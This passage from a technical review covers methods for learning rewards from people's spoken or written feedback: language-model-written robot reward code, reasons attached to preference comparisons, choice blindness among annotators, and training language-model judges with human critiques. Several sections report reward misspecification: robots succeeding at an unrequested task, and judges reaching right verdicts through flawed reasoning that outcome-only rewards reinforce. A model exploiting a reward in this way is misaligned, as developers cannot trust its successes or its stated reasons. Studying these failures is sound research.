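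Their system uses language models for three jobs. The first is to rewrite the remark so that it makes sense on its own. If someone has asked for the ball to start further back and then says "no, get it to the center", the model uses the earlier remarks and images of the last attempt to rewrite this as an instruction to push the ball to the centre of the target while still starting further back. Next, a model plans the task in stages, and another writes the reward code. The robot trains on several versions of the code, and the person picks the result they like best.

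The researchers collected 116 remarks, in sequences of two to four, from hired annotators in five simulated environments. People were more satisfied with the new behaviour after 86% of their remarks, and the robots' average success rate was 87%. The system did much better than Eureka when a remark changed what the task required, but not when it only corrected how the robot did the same task. Rewriting the remark mattered most when its meaning depended on the conversation. Without that step, such remarks left people more satisfied about 70% of the time, down from about 85%.

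People could choose among several trained robots, so the satisfaction figure partly reflects their choice and not just how well their remarks were translated. Annotators could word their remarks freely, but they were not supposed to refer to the past, as in "pause above the sphere, then continue", because the reward code kept no record of whether the robot had already paused. Robots trained on that remark stopped above the sphere and stayed there.

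### Errors that remain

According to Tayal and colleagues, code generated from verbal feedback must compile, run and accurately reflect what the person meant. A computer can check whether code compiles and runs, and *ROSETTA* sends any error messages back to the language model to fix. Checking the meaning is much harder. Each reward function comes with its own test of success, so a robot can have a high success rate while doing something nobody asked for. This often happened when a remark was phrased unusually. The language model mostly ignored the remark and returned the old reward almost unchanged, and the robot succeeded at the old task.

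The language model can also copy mistakes from old code into new code. In one sequence, a reward function rewarded the robot for aiming slightly too high when picking up an apple. The robot learned the task anyway, partly by luck. After the next remark, the model repeated the mistake in the new reward function, and the robot never lowered its gripper far enough. Its success rate and the annotator's satisfaction score were both zero.

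A subtler problem is that people rarely mention numbers, which reward code needs. In response to "Way too fast. Let's slow it down", *ROSETTA* subtracted 0.5 from the reward whenever the speed was above 0.02. The language model had to make up both the limit and the penalty, and it can easily get the balance between rewards and penalties wrong. One annotator asked the robot to push a ball along the table to a place beside a bin instead of picking it up. The code penalized the robot for opening its gripper, but the bonus for getting the ball to the right place was larger, so the most successful robots picked the ball up. The annotator preferred one that pushed the ball gently but never got it there.

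*Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports a similar error when a language model worked from a task description instead of a remark. The model wrote a reward for a simulated walker and correctly chose forward speed, upright posture and body height as the features. But it penalised walking faster than one metre per second and standing taller than 1.2 metres, though neither was a fault in that task.

The language models in *QuickLAP* and *ROSETTA* are now old, and newer ones probably ignore fewer remarks and copy fewer mistakes. But better models will still have trouble with numbers, because "way too fast" doesn't specify the speed the person would accept. They also can't use a measurement that the robot doesn't have. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) warns that reward code can be precise and still miss what people want if its variables leave out something important, as with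 the noisy robot whose designer never listed noise.

In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), a language model reads a written description of the goal and judges which of two options fits it better, and the system fits a reward function to those judgements. This matched the true reward more closely than asking the model for a reward function directly in nearly all the settings tested, although it needed far more calls to the model. The judgements still depend on the description. If it doesn't indicate how much speed someone would give up for quiet, the model can't reliably judge between two runs when the answer depends on that trade-off.

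*Residual Reward Models* starts with a language model's reward and learns a correction to add to it from preferences between pairs of trajectories, which a person can judge. In one locomotion task, the language model's reward was higher for staying still, so the correction had to cancel part of that reward before it could help.

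## Using the reasons people give for a comparison

Many researchers ask people to pick the better of two trajectories and then say why. They collect both because a comparison doesn't show which feature decided it, and a remark seldom shows how much a feature matters.

Suppose the cleaning robot's owner prefers the slower, carpet-free route B to route A. As before, someone who hates wet carpets (weights of −2 and −0.1) and someone who likes long cleaning (0 and +0.3) would both make that choice with probability 0.82. If the robot assigned equal probability to these two kinds of owner before the choice, it still does afterwards.

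The owner then adds, "A wet the carpet." Suppose the carpet-hater would give that reason 90% of the time and the lover of long cleaning 10% of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by how much likelier each piece of evidence is under the first set of weights:

odds = 1 × (0.82 / 0.82) × (0.90 / 0.10) = 9 to 1

This changes which route the robot chooses. At even odds, the average weights are −1 and +0.1, so the robot chooses the hour-long route D over the 10-minute route C. At odds of 9 to 1, the averages are −1.8 and −0.06, so it chooses C.

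The result depends entirely on the factor of nine, which is an assumption about how people come up with reasons. Researchers have used several versions of this assumption.

### Asking which feature mattered most

When Basu and colleagues asked which feature was most responsible for each preference, they assumed that people usually name the one that contributes most to the difference in return:

P(naming a feature) = e^(β × its contribution) / sum of e^(β × contribution) over all features

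A feature's contribution is the absolute value of its weight times the difference in that feature between the two trajectories. β measures how reliably people name the feature that contributes most. For the person who hates carpet, the carpet contributes 2 and the extra time 0.5. For the other person, the carpet contributes 0 and the extra time 1.5. A β of 1.46 gives the 90% and 10% used above.

The question also gives evidence about the size of a weight, which a complaint alone doesn't. Someone with weights of −0.5 and +0.2 would choose route B just as often and could truthfully complain about the carpet. But the extra minutes contribute more to that person's choice, so they would name the carpet as the main reason only about a third of the time.

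The formula doesn't depend on whether the named feature favours the chosen trajectory. If the person who hates carpet picked B and answered "time", the software would treat time as important, even though the extra minutes counted against B. Basu and colleagues considered a stricter formula but chose this one so that the reason would still be informative if the person made a mistake in the comparison.

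In their user study, 10 students answered 20 plain comparisons of driving and 20 with the extra question. The researchers learned a reward from each set and showed the participants how a car would drive under each reward in 10 test situations. Participants chose the drive based on the second set 74% of the time. Each comparison in that set required two answers, so some of the advantage may come from having more data.

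In a pilot study, people's comparisons were much more consistent with their estimated rewards when they were also asked the feature question. The estimate of the comparison formula's own β rose from 1.6 to 5.65. Participants in the main study also felt that explaining their choices helped them compare. However, the software had selected pairs that differed in only a few features, which may have made the choices easier.

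Letting people answer "I don't know" also helped. In a simulation with one set of true weights, it raised the probability the learner gave to those weights from 0.012 to 0.016. When the software also tried to predict who would skip a question, that probability fell to 0.003, apparently because the prediction interfered with the choice of questions. Offering the option but ignoring skipped questions is therefore safer.

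### Turning comments into highlights

When people choose from a menu of features, they can only pick what the designer thought of, and they need to understand the list. *PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) let people explain their choices in their own words. Participants watched pairs of videos of a simulated robot moving among three people to reach a star, chose one video from each pair, and could then write a comment. GPT-4 matched the comment to three features (distance to the goal, distance to people and speed) and labelled each relevant feature as positive or negative and high or low. For example, it coded a comment about a slower pace as "speed: positive, low".

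The software next searched the preferred video for the stretch where the robot was slowest. This stretch is a highlight, and training raises its reward if the comment was positive or lowers it if the comment was negative:

loss = comparison loss − a × (reward of good highlights) + b × (reward of bad highlights)

The constants a and b set how much the comments count.

A highlight marks a good moment without identifying the property that made it good. If the cleaning robot's owner says that route B stayed off the carpet, this method would reward the part of the run farthest from the carpet, along with whatever else was happening there. The coding can also be inconsistent. GPT-4 coded one remark about a slower pace as low speed being good, and a nearly identical one as high speed being bad. Both readings are reasonable, but the first rewards the slowest stretch and the second penalises the fastest.

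Two groups of 20 crowdworkers each provided 400 preferences, and only one group could add comments. The robot trained with comments reached a reward of just above 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the robot trained on preferences alone. People who had a preference explained it 61% of the time.

Holk and colleagues also compared GPT-4's coding with a human reader's. GPT-4 identified 86% of the features and 77% of the sentiments correctly, but about 12% of the features it found weren't in the comments. Most of its errors were still consistent with the robot's general goal, which was in the prompt. Such errors do less harm to the task, but they are a problem if the aim is to learn what one particular person wants. Newer language models probably make fewer of them.

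Training on reasons without comparisons worked poorly, even when the reasons were accurate. In a simulated running task, software supplied the reasons by checking the robot's forward speed. Training on 200 comparisons with reasons gave a final reward of 2,378. Training on the reasons alone gave 635, and doubling the number of queries raised this only to 968.

### Learning from what people leave out

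Someone who explains a choice by mentioning only the carpet may also be implying that the time didn't matter. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) used such omissions to create more training data. Their software keeps the person's choice but swaps the features the person didn't mention.

For the cleaning robot, the new pair is a carpet-free route that takes 10 minutes and a carpet-crossing route that takes 15. The software assumes the owner would still choose the first. The carpet-hater would choose it with probability 0.92 and the lover of long cleaning with probability 0.18, so this invented comparison favours the carpet-hater's weights by about 5 to 1. If there are six features and the owner gives one as the reason, the software can swap the other five in 31 combinations.

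The disadvantage is that people may care about things they don't mention. The person who objected to the carpet also slightly dislikes waiting, but didn't say so because the carpet was enough to decide the choice. The chosen route takes five minutes longer in the original pair and five minutes less in the invented pair, so a linear model trained on both gives time no weight. The robot would then rate a 10-minute clean and an otherwise identical hour-long one equally.

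Peng and colleagues also asked people which option was better on each feature, and gave these answers the same weight in training as the overall choices. In simulations of choosing mushrooms, the combined method needed fewer examples than learning from ordinary comparisons. The advantage was largest when only one of the mushrooms' six features mattered. The method also worked with real descriptions of flight preferences, which GPT-4 converted into lists of relevant features.

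The researchers then tested three kinds of question on 36 people, 12 in each group, and the results agreed with the simulations. Judging every feature took significantly longer than making plain comparisons. The group that made comparisons and also described the important features did not take significantly longer, but with so few people, a moderate difference could easily go undetected. More importantly, the researchers told participants how much each mushroom feature was worth and taught them to calculate the totals. The study therefore shows that people can explain a rule they have just learned, but not whether they know the reasons for their own preferences.

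Swapping features is also difficult outside such tasks. Peng and colleagues give the example of toxicity in text, which is hard to swap between two responses without changing anything else.

The method in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* also learns from what people don't mention, but it asks them to watch one trajectory and say how it should change, whereas the other methods ask them to choose between two. The software then compares that trajectory with an imagined, improved one. The imagined trajectory may be impossible. For example, a robot can't keep off the carpet in a fully carpeted hall.

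Ten people used both this method and ordinary comparisons, with 20 queries per method, to train a real robot arm to fetch a spoon without passing over a pan. They scored the language method 23.9% higher on average and took 11.3% less time per query, including typing, probably because they had only one video to watch. But eight found comparisons convenient, and only six found language convenient. The system also needed 321 recorded runs and 496 sentences beforehand to learn how words relate to movements, and it could handle only remarks about objects in those recordings.

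### Newer work with robots

These methods all aim to stop a reward model from learning the wrong explanation for a choice. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* tests this directly with a simulated robot that has to move the larger of two cubes. In the training examples for picking up a cube, the larger one is always red, so a model that learned to reward the color red instead of size would predict every training choice correctly.

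The method represents each trajectory as a list of numbers and the reason, "the cube is larger", as a direction in the same space. It splits each trajectory into a part along that direction and a remainder. If the trajectory is (3, 4) and the reason points along the first axis, the two parts are (3, 0) and (0, 4). Training makes the first part account for the choice and penalises any difference in reward that comes from the second. The training tasks share this reason but use different colours. In another task, the larger cube is always blue, so colour can't account for the choices in both.

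The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often each reward model preferred the correct trajectory for picking up a cube:

| Training | Using object measurements | Using images |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, one task | 54% | 17% |
| Comparisons, two tasks | 60% | 17% |
| Reasons as an additional prediction task | 62% | 29% |
| Reasons used to split the trajectory | 82% | 71% |

An accuracy of 17% means the model was mostly choosing by colour. The third row adapts the method of Peng and colleagues, and its weak results suggest that adding reasons to the training data isn't enough if colour can still explain the choice. Not every comparison needs a reason, since the splitting method still reached 78% on object measurements when only a quarter of the comparisons had one.

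Software wrote all of these reasons. In a second group of tasks, it chose them with a formula much like the one Basu and colleagues used for people, so features that contributed more to the preference were more likely to be given as the reason. The results show what a reward model can do with reliable reasons, and the paper acknowledges that reasons from real people may be noisy.

Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) worked with real people and robots in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. Their annotators name any qualities they consider relevant, such as speed or hygiene, and choose the better trajectory on each one, rather than choosing an overall winner and then explaining the choice. This helps when two trajectories have different faults. When putting toast on a plate, for example, the robot might use its gripper's fingers instead of the spatula in one trajectory,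 and use the spatula but drop the toast in the other.

A single reward model takes the trajectory and the name of the quality as input, and trains on each judgement with the Bradley–Terry formula. Because the quality is written in words, judgements about "speed" can also inform the score for "fast". The policy then learns from recorded runs labelled with their scores, and the designer gives it high target scores for every quality.

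Across the four real tasks, this method beat the next best one by an average of 38 percentage points. On the toast task, people made 1,477 judgements about 295 pairs and used 41 different labels. Judging one quality was about 50% faster than choosing an overall winner, but people judged about five qualities per pair.

Part of the benefit could come from having more labels, so Torne and colleagues gave ordinary comparisons the same number of labels in simulation. On one task the difference was small, with a success rate of 84% against 79%. On the other, the new method was much faster. The recorded runs showed quick movements only towards the left peg, but the robot learned to move quickly towards the right one too.

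Another advantage of naming the qualities separately is that people can answer a question like "Which run was more hygienic?" by judging the videos, without having to examine their own minds as they would for "Why did you prefer it?" But separate judgements don't show how much speed someone would sacrifice for hygiene, so the designer has to decide that when choosing the target scores.

### Written reasons in language-model training

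Preference datasets for language models often contain only the choices, so some researchers have used a model to write the reasons. *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (2024) found that adding such reasons reduced the amount of preference data needed and made models less biased towards long answers.

*RationalRewards* (2026) applies the idea to models that generate and edit images. A larger model writes a reason for each recorded preference, and a filter keeps only the reasons consistent with the preferences, about 72% of them. The resulting reward model needed 10 to 20 times less data than comparable ones, which the researchers attribute to the larger model's existing knowledge.

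These reasons are easy to produce, but they are a model's account of why someone might have made a choice. They aren't human feedback, because the person who made the choice didn't give them. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) instead starts from an existing set of written rationales and turns them into checklists for training language-model judges.

### People may not know why they chose

The strongest objection to using people's reasons is that those reasons may not be what caused their choices. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one experiment, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position, and they instead described nonexistent differences between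 the pairs.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people which of two faces was more attractive, secretly swapped the pictures, and then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and often gave detailed reasons for preferring the face they had rejected, an effect called choice blindness.

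It also occurs in the kind of work that trains reward models. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare pairs of AI responses. For four of each person's 20 pairs, Wu presented the rejected response as their choice on the next page and asked them to justify it. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One person chose an explanation of how the planet Venus became associated with Lucifer, then praised the other response as "specific and accurate", although it said that Lucifer was a planet.

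The reasons people gave after an unnoticed swap didn't differ in length or timing from their genuine ones, so a designer can't filter them out by looking for short or hasty answers. Some of these reasons described the response the person had actually chosen, which suggests that people can retain some trace of their original choice.

These experiments show that people can explain a choice they didn't make, but not that they usually do so. Nobody swaps the responses in ordinary annotation. Nisbett and Wilson also thought that people's reports would be accurate when the real cause was noticeable and plausible. By that account, people should be able to report that a soaked carpet affected their choice, but probably not that the side of the screen a video appeared on did.

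A reason can be useful even if it doesn't explain the choice. Suppose a robot's owner clicked on route B only because it was on the right of the screen, but gave the reason "A wet the carpet." The owner may still hate wet carpets, and the robot should learn to keep carpets dry rather than to choose routes shown on the right. Reasons are harmful when people name a feature they don't care about or leave out one they do.

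Even a moderate amount of this can change what the robot does. Suppose half of all reasons are just the first plausible thing that comes to mind, and that in those cases both kinds of owner mention the carpet 60% of the time. The carpet-hater now mentions it with probability 0.75 and the other owner with probability 0.35. The odds after hearing this reason are only about 2 to 1, so the robot goes back to preferring the hour-long clean. A robot that kept using the factor of nine would be far too confident.

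Random mistakes are less of a problem. When Basu and colleagues simulated people whose reasons ranged from random to perfect, the results ranged from those of comparisons alone to those of perfect users. But random mistakes tend to cancel out, unlike those caused by a shared habit of blaming the most noticeable thing.

### Testing reasons against other choices

A designer can use a person's comparisons to decide how much weight to give their reasons. They can set some of the comparisons aside, train the reward model on the rest with different weights on the reasons, and keep the weight that gives the best predictions of the choices set aside. If the best weight is zero, that person's reasons don't improve the predictions.

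The test works best on pairs of routes for which the possible explanations predict different choices. Routes C and D both avoid the carpet, but D takes 50 minutes longer. An owner who wants to avoid the carpet would choose C 99% of the time, while one who prefers long cleaning would almost always choose D. If an owner gives the carpet as their reason but then picks D, that reason was misleading.

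None of the studies described here weighted people's reasons in this way. Basu and colleagues came closest. They estimated from pilot users how closely the named features matched those users' rewards, which gave a β of 3.8, and then used a more cautious 2.5. But they used one value for everybody and didn't choose it by testing how well it predicted held-out comparisons. Their 74% result shows that the richer questions led to a reward that the same people preferred in new situations. *RationalRewards* checks each reason only against the choice that the model wrote it to explain, and an invented reason can easily pass that check.

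The test needs a fair amount of data from each person. Participants in the study by Holk and colleagues judged only 20 pairs. If a designer held out five of them, a reward model no better than chance would still get at least four right about 19% of the time. Estimating one setting for a group and adjusting it for individuals as their answers accumulate would be more practical.

The choices may be unreliable too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts. A careless choice could therefore reduce the weight given to a sound reason. Showing some pairs twice would help to reveal careless choices, and randomising the positions of the options would keep a habit of clicking on one side from looking like a preference.

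Giving a false reason can even change a person's later choices to match it. Wu cites research in which people's later choices shifted towards the faces they had been led to believe they preferred. Someone who has just blamed the carpet may pay more attention to carpets in the next comparison, which would make the reason look accurate. Researchers should therefore collect the held-out comparisons before the person explains anything.

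The layout of the form may also matter. Holk and colleagues kept only the chosen video on the screen while people wrote comments, to help them remember it. Wu's form also showed a single response, which made it easy for people to justify whichever response they saw. Showing both options with the chosen one marked would make it easier to check a reason against the alternative.

Reading behaviour could provide independent evidence about the reasons people give. If someone's reason concerns a paragraph they skipped, it probably didn't cause their choice. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) used mouse movements to record which parts of two responses people read before choosing. People reread a response in about half of the trials, most often the one they went on to choose, and rereading was associated with greater agreement between annotators.

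## Training language-model judges on human critiques

People who compare AI responses often explain their choices in writing, and those explanations can help train a model to make such comparisons for them. The model is usually a generative reward model, a language model that writes a critique of two responses before choosing the better one. Unlike a Bradley–Terry reward model, which only produces scores, it can use the critique to count words or check a calculation, and a developer can read what it wrote.

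Most developers train these judges with an outcome reward, which is 1 if the verdict matches the human choice and 0 if it doesn't. The judge's critique doesn't affect this reward. With human critiques, developers can add a process reward that depends on the quality of the judge's critique.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Outcome rewards work well in mathematics because bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer. A judge choosing between two responses, however, has only two possible answers. Suppose it finds the real difference between the responses in 60% of pairs and guesses in the rest. Half the guesses are right, so 80% of its verdicts are correct, and a quarter of its correct verdicts are lucky guesses. If each question had 1,000 possible answers and the judge still guessed 40% of the time, only about one in 1,500 correct answers would be a lucky guess.

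*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* gives an example with two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. A person preferred the first because the second contained historical errors, such as blaming the revolution mainly on the weakness of Louis XVI. The judge also chose the first, but in its critique it called both answers factually correct and praised the first for its structure. An outcome reward would reinforce the mistaken critique along with the correct verdict.

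On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences with written reasons, the researchers found flawed critiques behind 26.1% of the right verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% of those from RM-R1, a judge with 7 billion parameters. Such mismatches were extremely rare on mathematics problems.

These rates depend heavily on the test. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also used HelpSteer3 and found a rate of only 12.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The earlier test required the judge's main arguments to overlap with the human ones, so extra arguments could count against a critique. *R-Align* instead used Gemini 3 Pro to check whether the critique contained the decisive points of a reference critique, which Gemini 3 Pro had compiled from the human critiques. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate on this test, at 5.6%, but that figure is hard to trust because the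 same model wrote the reference and graded the critiques.

Training on verdicts alone can make critiques worse. When Lai and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter judge this way, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts that came with wrong reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reports a similar decline in critique quality. After training on verdicts alone, one judge seemed to pick a winner first and then praise it, as the share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%.

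Bad reasons matter most when a judge is used to train another model. Lai and colleagues compared two judges that were almost equally accurate on HelpSteer3 (74.1% and 74.7%) but gave wrong reasons for 40% and 59% of their correct verdicts. When they used each judge to train the same language model, the reward rose steadily in both cases, but the model trained with the second judge got much worse on tests of reasoning, coding and conversation. Across all the judges they tried, the trained model's performance had a correlation of 0.95 with the share of pairs for which the judge gave both a correct verdict and sound reasons, compared with 0.37 for accuracy alone. The comparison included only a few judges, several of them versions of the same model, so the exact correlations mean little. The decline of the model trained with the second judge is better evidence that an accurate judge can still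 have a serious fault.

### The critiques in HelpSteer3

The four methods discussed here all take their human critiques from HelpSteer3, a 2025 dataset that covers general conversation, programming, science and several languages. Each entry has a prompt, two responses, a preference and written feedback from up to three evaluators.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* quotes an entry in which a user asks whether Margaret Thatcher hypnotised her ministers, then insists that a "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted it. One response suggests that Geoffrey Howe may have described himself as "mesmerized" by Thatcher and explains the difference between metaphors and literal claims. The other says no source supports the claim that Howe was hypnotised. Two evaluators objected that there was no evidence for the "mesmerized" remark, and one of them called the discussion of metaphors irrelevant. These objections are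 descriptions under the working definition, because an unsupported claim would be a fault in other responses too.

The feedback needs cleaning before software can use it. Evaluators repeat and contradict one another, and some comments, such as "The response is perfectly helpful", give no reason. To build a test set, the researchers had GPT-5 turn the feedback for each pair into a checklist of separate, specific points. They told it to keep only problems and errors, so a judge gets no credit on this checklist for identifying what a response did well. They kept 1,000 pairs with between three and seven points each. The checklist for the Thatcher entry has three.

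### Rewarding overlap with a human critique

The method in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, called RM-NLHF, treats the human critique as an answer key. For each critique that the judge writes during training, it does the following:

1. A second language model, GPT-5 mini, picks out the core arguments in the human critique and in the judge's. A core argument is one strong enough to justify the choice by itself. If the human critique identifies a fatal error, that error is the only human argument that counts.
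2. GPT-5 mini matches the two lists. Two arguments match only if they mean the same thing and praise or blame the same response.
3. It calculates precision, the share of the judge's arguments that match, and recall, the share of the human arguments that the judge found. It combines them into an F1 score:

   F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

4. If F1 is above 0.5, the process reward is 1. Otherwise it is 0.

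The total reward is then

- −1 if the judge didn't follow the required format
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 + λ × process reward if the verdict is right

where λ is between 0 and 1 and sets how much the critique counts.

Suppose the person made two core arguments and the judge made three, of which one matches. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4, so the judge earns no process reward. With two matches, F1 would be 0.8 and the judge would earn the reward. The cut-off can be harsh on a judge that finds the one fatal error the person named but adds two other core arguments. Its precision is 1/3 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is exactly 0.5, which isn't enough to earn the reward.

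The judge receives no process reward for a wrong verdict, because wrong verdicts almost always came with bad critiques. Without this condition, accuracy fell, and the overlap with human critiques stagnated or declined late in training.

The judge learns from these rewards through group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It writes several critiques of the same pair, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and those below average less likely. Suppose it writes eight critiques, of which three have a right verdict and sound reasons, three have a right verdict and poor reasons, and two have a wrong verdict. The table shows how far each reward is from the group's average, with λ set to 1. (RM-NLHF also divides these differences by the group's standard deviation.)

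| Critique | Outcome reward only | With process reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, sound reasons | +0.25 | +0.88 |
| Right verdict, poor reasons | +0.25 | −0.13 |
| Wrong verdict | −0.75 | −1.13 |

The outcome reward reinforces lucky guesses as much as sound critiques, while the process reward discourages lucky guesses. The process reward also helps when all eight verdicts are right, because the outcome reward alone would then be the same for every critique and the judge would learn nothing from the pair.

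### How accurate is the overlap score?

To test the score, the researchers labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect and compared three ways of predicting their labels:

| What the language model does | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the critique without a human one | 73% | 49% |
| Measures overlap with all human arguments (F1) | 86% | 78% |
| Measures overlap with core human arguments (F1) | 92% | 86% |

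The human critique helps because finding the same argument in two texts is easier than deciding whether the argument is true. But the 86% accuracy represents 42 of only 49 critiques, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 93%. The difference in accuracy between using all arguments and using only core ones amounts to three or four critiques.

The same uncertainty affects the measured rates of wrong reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored the reasons, mislabelled 4 of the 49 critiques. If it mislabelled right and wrong reasons at that same rate, a true rate of 21% would appear as 26%.

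### Predicting the reward where nobody wrote a critique

Human critiques are expensive, and most preference datasets don't have any. Only 36,255 of the 164,062 pairs used to train RM-NLHF, about 22%, had one. The simplest solution, using the process reward on those pairs and only the outcome reward on the rest, performed worse in a trial than using the outcome reward everywhere. This may be because the two groups of pairs then had conflicting rewards.

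*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* instead trains a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward. MetaRM starts as a copy of the judge with its last layer replaced so that it outputs one number. It reads the prompt, the two responses and the judge's critique, and is trained on the pairs that have human critiques to minimise the squared error between its prediction and the actual reward. On the other pairs, the judge earns 1 for a correct verdict, or MetaRM's prediction if that is higher.

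The judge's critiques change during training, so a MetaRM that has seen only early critiques becomes less accurate. RM-NLHF therefore updates the MetaRM at every step, just before using it. In a trial where only half the pairs kept their human critiques, the updated MetaRM worked about as well as having critiques for all of them. It scored only 0.6 and 0.8 percentage points higher, on two judges, than a MetaRM that was never updated, which is a small gain given that the updates complicate training.

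### What the process reward added

The researchers tested the finished judges on seven sets of human preferences and other comparisons. They report an average accuracy of 0.6481 for the 7-billion-parameter judge, but that figure covers only the first six results. The average across all seven is 0.634. The averages reported for the other versions include all seven, so the mistake exaggerates the method's advantage.

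| Version of the 7B judge | Printed average | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.8% | 63.4% |
| MetaRM also learns from verdicts on uncritiqued pairs | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| Process reward even for wrong verdicts | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| No process reward | 61.6% | 61.6% |

The process reward therefore added 1.9 points, not 3.2. It improved the result on all seven tests, so the benefit is probably real. The researchers also conclude that MetaRM should learn only from HelpSteer3, but the corrected advantage of doing so is 0.1 points (second row).

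The results were more impressive when the researchers used the judges to train another model. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model with the full judge, RM-NLHF, and another with an outcome-only judge, then had four language models compare the copies' answers to difficult prompts. The copy trained with RM-NLHF won 52.3% of comparisons and lost 39.4%, and the rest were ties. Its lead ranged from 5 percentage points when Qwen3-Max compared the answers to 23 when Gemini 3 Pro did. Its answers were also shorter, so a preference for longer answers doesn't explain its lead.

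The judges also differed when choosing the best of eight attempts at programming problems. The model's ordinary answers were correct 77% of the time. Choosing with RM-NLHF raised this to 86%, while choosing with the outcome-only judge lowered it to 75%.

Each training step took 196 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter judge, 26% longer than the 156 seconds with outcome rewards. For a 32-billion-parameter judge, the time rose 17%, from 655 to 766 seconds. These times assume that scoring runs while the judge is still writing other critiques. If scoring starts only after all the critiques are written, each step takes 289 seconds for the smaller judge. GPT-5 mini's fees are an additional cost.

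### Making sound reasons a condition

RM-NLHF still gives a lucky guess a reward of 1. Two other methods published in early 2026 give it nothing.

The method in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, which later work calls RC-GRPO, has the judge list its reasons in order of importance. Another language model matches them one to one with the reasons on a human checklist. The score is average precision, a measure from search engines that is higher when the right items come first. At each match, the software calculates what share of the judge's reasons so far have matched, then adds up these shares and divides by the number of reasons on the checklist.

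Suppose the checklist has four reasons and the judge gives three, of which the first and third match. The share is 1/1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, so the score is (1 + 0.67) / 4 = 0.42. If the judge had put its two matching reasons first, the score would have been (1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5. The final reward is this score multiplied by the outcome reward, so it is zero if the verdict is wrong or if none of the reasons match.

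The researchers compared this with outcome-only training on two judges. Average accuracy on two difficult benchmarks was 82.9% against 76.8% for the smaller judge and 84.6% against 80.3% for the larger. They also measured rationale consistency, the share of the human reasons that the judge found:

| Training | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 24% |
| Outcome reward only | 21% | 17% |
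| Outcome and rationale reward | 37% | 25% |

Both kinds of training produced nearly the same accuracy on the training pairs, so the difference would not have been visible from the verdicts alone. The improvement mostly did not carry over to creative writing, where different annotators had written the reasons. The method prevented a decline there but taught the judge little about what those annotators valued.

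Lai and colleagues use a simpler rule in R-Align. The judge receives a reward of 1 if its verdict is right and a language model decides that its critique contains the decisive points of a reference critique. Otherwise, the reward is 0. On HelpSteer3, this reduced the share of right verdicts with wrong reasons to 29.2%, compared with 46.9% after training that rewarded only the verdict. Language models trained with these judges also averaged higher scores on eight benchmarks, at 61.7 against 59.4 with the larger judge and 59.7 against 57.6 with the smaller.

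However, most of the reference critiques in R-Align are not human feedback. For the HelpSteer3 pairs, Gemini 3 Pro combined the evaluators' comments, but for the other datasets it wrote an explanation after seeing only which response had won. *RationalRewards* generates reasons in much the same way. R-Align's results therefore show that checking a judge's reasons against reference critiques can help, but not how much of the benefit depends on people having written those critiques.

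### From critiques to rubrics

A single number gives the judge little guidance on how to improve its critique. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses human critiques to teach a model to write a rubric for each pair of responses. Each rubric lists one to five key points that a good critique should mention, such as "Response B miscalculates the total."

The method uses two models besides the judge, and neither is needed once training is over. The rubric generator sees the prompt and both responses, but not the human critique or preference. The verifier compares the judge's critique with the rubric and gives each keypoint one of three labels:

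- Match: the critique covers the keypoint correctly.
- Missing: the critique leaves it out or covers only part of it.
- Incorrect: the critique contradicts it, for example by saying that the total is right.

The score treats contradicting a keypoint as worse than leaving it out:

score = 2 × matches / (2 × matches + missing + 2 × incorrect)

If three of a rubric's five keypoints match, one is missing and one is incorrect, the score is 6 / (6 + 1 + 2) = 0.67. Leaving out the incorrect point would raise it to 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75, and getting that point right would raise it to 8 / (8 + 1) = 0.89. With the setting Li and colleagues used, a right verdict earns 1 plus half the score, or 1.33 in the first case, and a wrong verdict earns 0.

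The rubric generator first learns from 12,000 HelpSteer3 pairs. A larger model, Qwen3.7-Max, turns each human critique into a reference rubric, and the generator learns to produce similar ones. The generator continues to learn while the judge trains. On the 12,000 pairs, it earns a higher reward if its rubric ranks the judge's critiques in the same order as the reference rubric does, with right verdicts always ahead of wrong ones. Another 48,000 pairs have no human critiques. For these, a rubric only has to score critiques with right verdicts above those with wrong ones, so the generator gets no direct guidance about which reasons matter to people.

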